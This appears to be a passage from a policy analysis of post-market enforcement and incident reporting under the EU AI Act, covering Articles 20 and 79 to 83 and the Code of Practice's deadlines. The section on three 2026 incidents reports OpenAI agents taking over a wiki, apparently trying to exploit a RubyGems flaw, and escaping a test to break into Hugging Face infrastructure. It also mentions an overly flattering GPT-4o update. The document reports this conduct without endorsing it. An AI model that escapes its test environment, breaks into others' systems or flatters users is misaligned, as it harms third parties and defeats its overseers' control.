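The provider must act first if it has reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act. Article 20 of the Act requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and to tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

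If the provider does too little, the European Commission's *Article 79* gives national authorities a procedure for stepping in:

1. An authority with "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the provider fails to do so, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
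4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. For practices that the Act prohibits, the period is 30 days.

If another country or the Commission objects, Article 81 normally gives the Commission six months to decide. A provider that contests a national ban could therefore keep selling its system in other countries for much of that time.

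Article 79 uses the definition of risk from the EU's 2019 law on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable". Under Article 79, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas Article 9 initially leaves that decision to the provider. But the authority has to find the problem, evaluate the system and justify its conclusion, and the system normally stays on sale in the meantime.

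Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The competitor with the 6-point limit might have followed every harmonised standard, and an authority could still order it to remove the risk to women's rights. The presumption of conformity would not protect the competitor, because nobody would dispute that its tool conformed. The authority would first have to consult the national body that protects the right concerned, and the Commission would then review whether the measure was justified. Article 82 is the Act's best remedy for lax limits, but it depends on an authority being willing to argue that a company that broke no rule must change its product.

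Authorities can also review a provider's decision to exempt its own system from the high-risk rules. Springlex's *Article 80 Procedure for dealing with AI systems classified by the provider* lets them evaluate the system if they have sufficient reason to think it is high-risk. They can then order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

An authority can act on missing paperwork without showing that the system is dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 83* applies if a provider has not registered its system, drawn up the declaration of conformity or attached the CE marking, or if the technical documentation is not available. The authority sets a deadline for fixing the fault and can take the system off the market if the fault persists, even if the system is harmless. The provider therefore still bears the burden of proof after the sale in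 this one respect, although having a poor safety file puts it at much less risk than having none.

### Powers without authorities

The Article 79 procedure has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*), but authorities can't yet enforce the main requirements for high-risk systems. The provider's duty to correct a faulty system takes effect only when those requirements do (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 20*). For now, the procedure is useful mainly against prohibited systems and breaches of the transparency rules.

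Sources disagree about when monitoring and incident reporting begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* states that both duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73, which set these duties, are in Chapter IX, and the Commission's Omnibus proposal postponed only parts of Chapter III. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, tells companies that incident reporting starts with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. As with the duty to register, the later dates make more sense in practice.

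Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and several were late. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, partly because of these delays, it did not say how many of the 27 countries had a working authority. Germany, the largest, was still completing its implementing law almost a year after the deadline. Designation alone is not enough, because an authority needs staff who can test a hiring tool as well as an address for companies' reports. Companies report incidents to the country where the harm occurred, so people in a country with a weak authority are less protected even if neighbouring countries are ready.

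Dividing responsibility can also cause delays. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises, such as a model developer's own chatbot, has to ask the office to act. The office can take up to four months to say whether it will.

### Faster deadlines for models

The Act's incident rules for the most capable models already apply. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. The Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

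For signatories, Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice* turns "undue delay" into a timetable. It compares with the rules for high-risk systems as follows:

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The national authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days (Code) |
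| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days (Code) |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days (Code) |
| Other serious harm | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | 15 days (Code) |
| Follow-up | A complete report if the first was incomplete | Every 4 weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Code) |
| Deadline for the authority to act | 7 days | None |
| Deadline for a provider outside the Code | Not applicable | "Without undue delay" |

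The Code and the Commission's guidelines both treat serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents in their own right. The Act's definition does not mention these breaches, so on a literal reading it covers them only if they lead to one of the four harms.

Signatories have also promised to search for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make reporting easy for users and for companies that build on their models. The first report on an incident covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the signatory has done about it. An analysis of the root cause can follow. As with high-risk systems, the deadlines run from awareness, and here they start when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

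In November 2025, three months after these duties began, the Future of Life Institute found no public frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had internal frameworks. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans for key areas of its operations.

### Three incidents and one report

In 2026 the AI Office learned of at least three incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got into trouble on other organisations' websites:

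| Incident | What happened | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki, May | Thousands of agents took over the site and used it as a discussion forum | Researchers revealed it in early September | Apparently not |
| RubyGems, May | Researchers say agents tried to exploit a security flaw in this software registry; OpenAI could not confirm that | Independent security researchers revealed it on 11 September | No |
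| Hugging Face, July | Agents escaped from a test and broke into part of the platform's infrastructure | OpenAI disclosed it | Yes |

The evidence is clearest for the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information.

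News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about the wiki incident. An AFP story of 11 September, printed in El Financiero as *Incidentes de OpenAI levantan alertas en la Comisión Europea*, reports the Commission as saying that OpenAI had informed it about the incident at Hugging Face, "a German collaborative platform (or wiki)" for software developers. This wording could suggest that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. But Hugging Face is not a German wiki, and the same story describes it correctly a few paragraphs earlier, so AFP or an editor probably confused the two incidents. A week later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the one at the German-language wiki. Euractiv's account is the better one, although the spokesperson's confirmation in its article concerns RubyGems, not the wiki.

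At a press briefing on 11 September, reporters asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier about claims that OpenAI's agents had attacked around ten more websites. He said it was high time for such providers to put their affairs in order and keep their advanced models under control.

### Did OpenAI have to report them?

Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report even the incident it did report. Bastians and Herbosch think the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported, though not necessarily the incidents that may follow it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

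The Act's wording leaves room for both views. Agents that break into a company's servers may cause serious harm to its property, and if they reach personal data they may also breach people's rights. The Code also gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report a serious cyberattack. But the break-in began in a test, and if the Act excludes testing before release, it may not require a report. The case for a duty to report would be weaker still if the next escape clearly did no serious damage.

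The other two incidents are further from the threshold. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) puts the wiki incident below it. Someone who ran the wiki might disagree, since the Act does not define how bad harm to property must be to count as "serious". If agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems and failed, that would be a "near miss" under the Code, meaning it could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories have to include data on near misses only when they report a related serious incident. Even then, the Code refers to patterns found by monitoring models on the market, so near misses during tests may not count.

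Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report narrowly. Companies have an incentive to do so, because reporting can bring more scrutiny. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face led to more questions from the AI Office and may soon lead to formal proceedings, whereas the office had no official notice of the May incidents until outsiders exposed them. The assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing weakens this incentive only a little. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

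The gap is more serious because the two incidents that OpenAI did not report happened in May, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. It isn't clear when OpenAI understood what its agents had done. But if it had known by June and the law had required reports of near misses, the AI Office could have asked how the company contained its agents, before they did greater damage. The Office could not yet have fined anyone, but it was already holding regular talks with developers.

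EU aviation law shows that a wider reporting duty is possible. It requires reports of events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was harmed, and has independent state bodies investigate accidents. For AI, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require independent investigation of incidents. California also has a reporting law, but state officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet its threshold. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI firms, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Reporting every near miss would overwhelm the AI Office with trivial failures, so a workable rule would need a narrower trigger, such as an agent leaving its test environment without permission.

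On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. The framework may well help, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

### Which harms can wait

Correction after release works well when users can see a fault and the provider runs the product on its own servers. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it withdrew the update by restoring an earlier version. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it could restore an earlier version of its model worldwide within 12 hours. Faults such as wrong answers about opening hours, clumsy translations or a filter that blocks harmless requests also suit this approach, because a pre-release check strict enough to catch them all would cost more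 than it saved.

Monitoring after release works less well for decisions about people. A bank can recalculate faulty credit scores and offer the loans again, but repairing a CV-screening tool doesn't help a rejected applicant if somebody else now has the job. Such harm also tends to stay hidden until someone compares thousands of cases, so a careful test before sale is more useful here than a quick report afterwards. Monitoring can still limit the number of people affected if the company or an authority looks for the pattern.

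Sudden harm can be over before any report is due. An AI-assisted attack could shut down a hospital's computers in an hour, while the shortest reporting deadline is two days. For critical infrastructure, that deadline applies only once the disruption is serious and irreversible, so the report may help protect other hospitals but not the one attacked. Signatories have five days to report a cyberattack that doesn't meet this threshold.

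When harm is irreversible, reporting it can only help to prevent a repetition. If someone used a model to make a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model would not stop the virus from spreading. The *Code of Practice* recognises this problem. Its list of what can contribute to a systemic risk includes risks that materialise too fast for safeguards to keep up, and risks that are difficult or impossible to reverse. In such cases, the evidence has to be convincing before release, and under the Code the developer decides whether it is.
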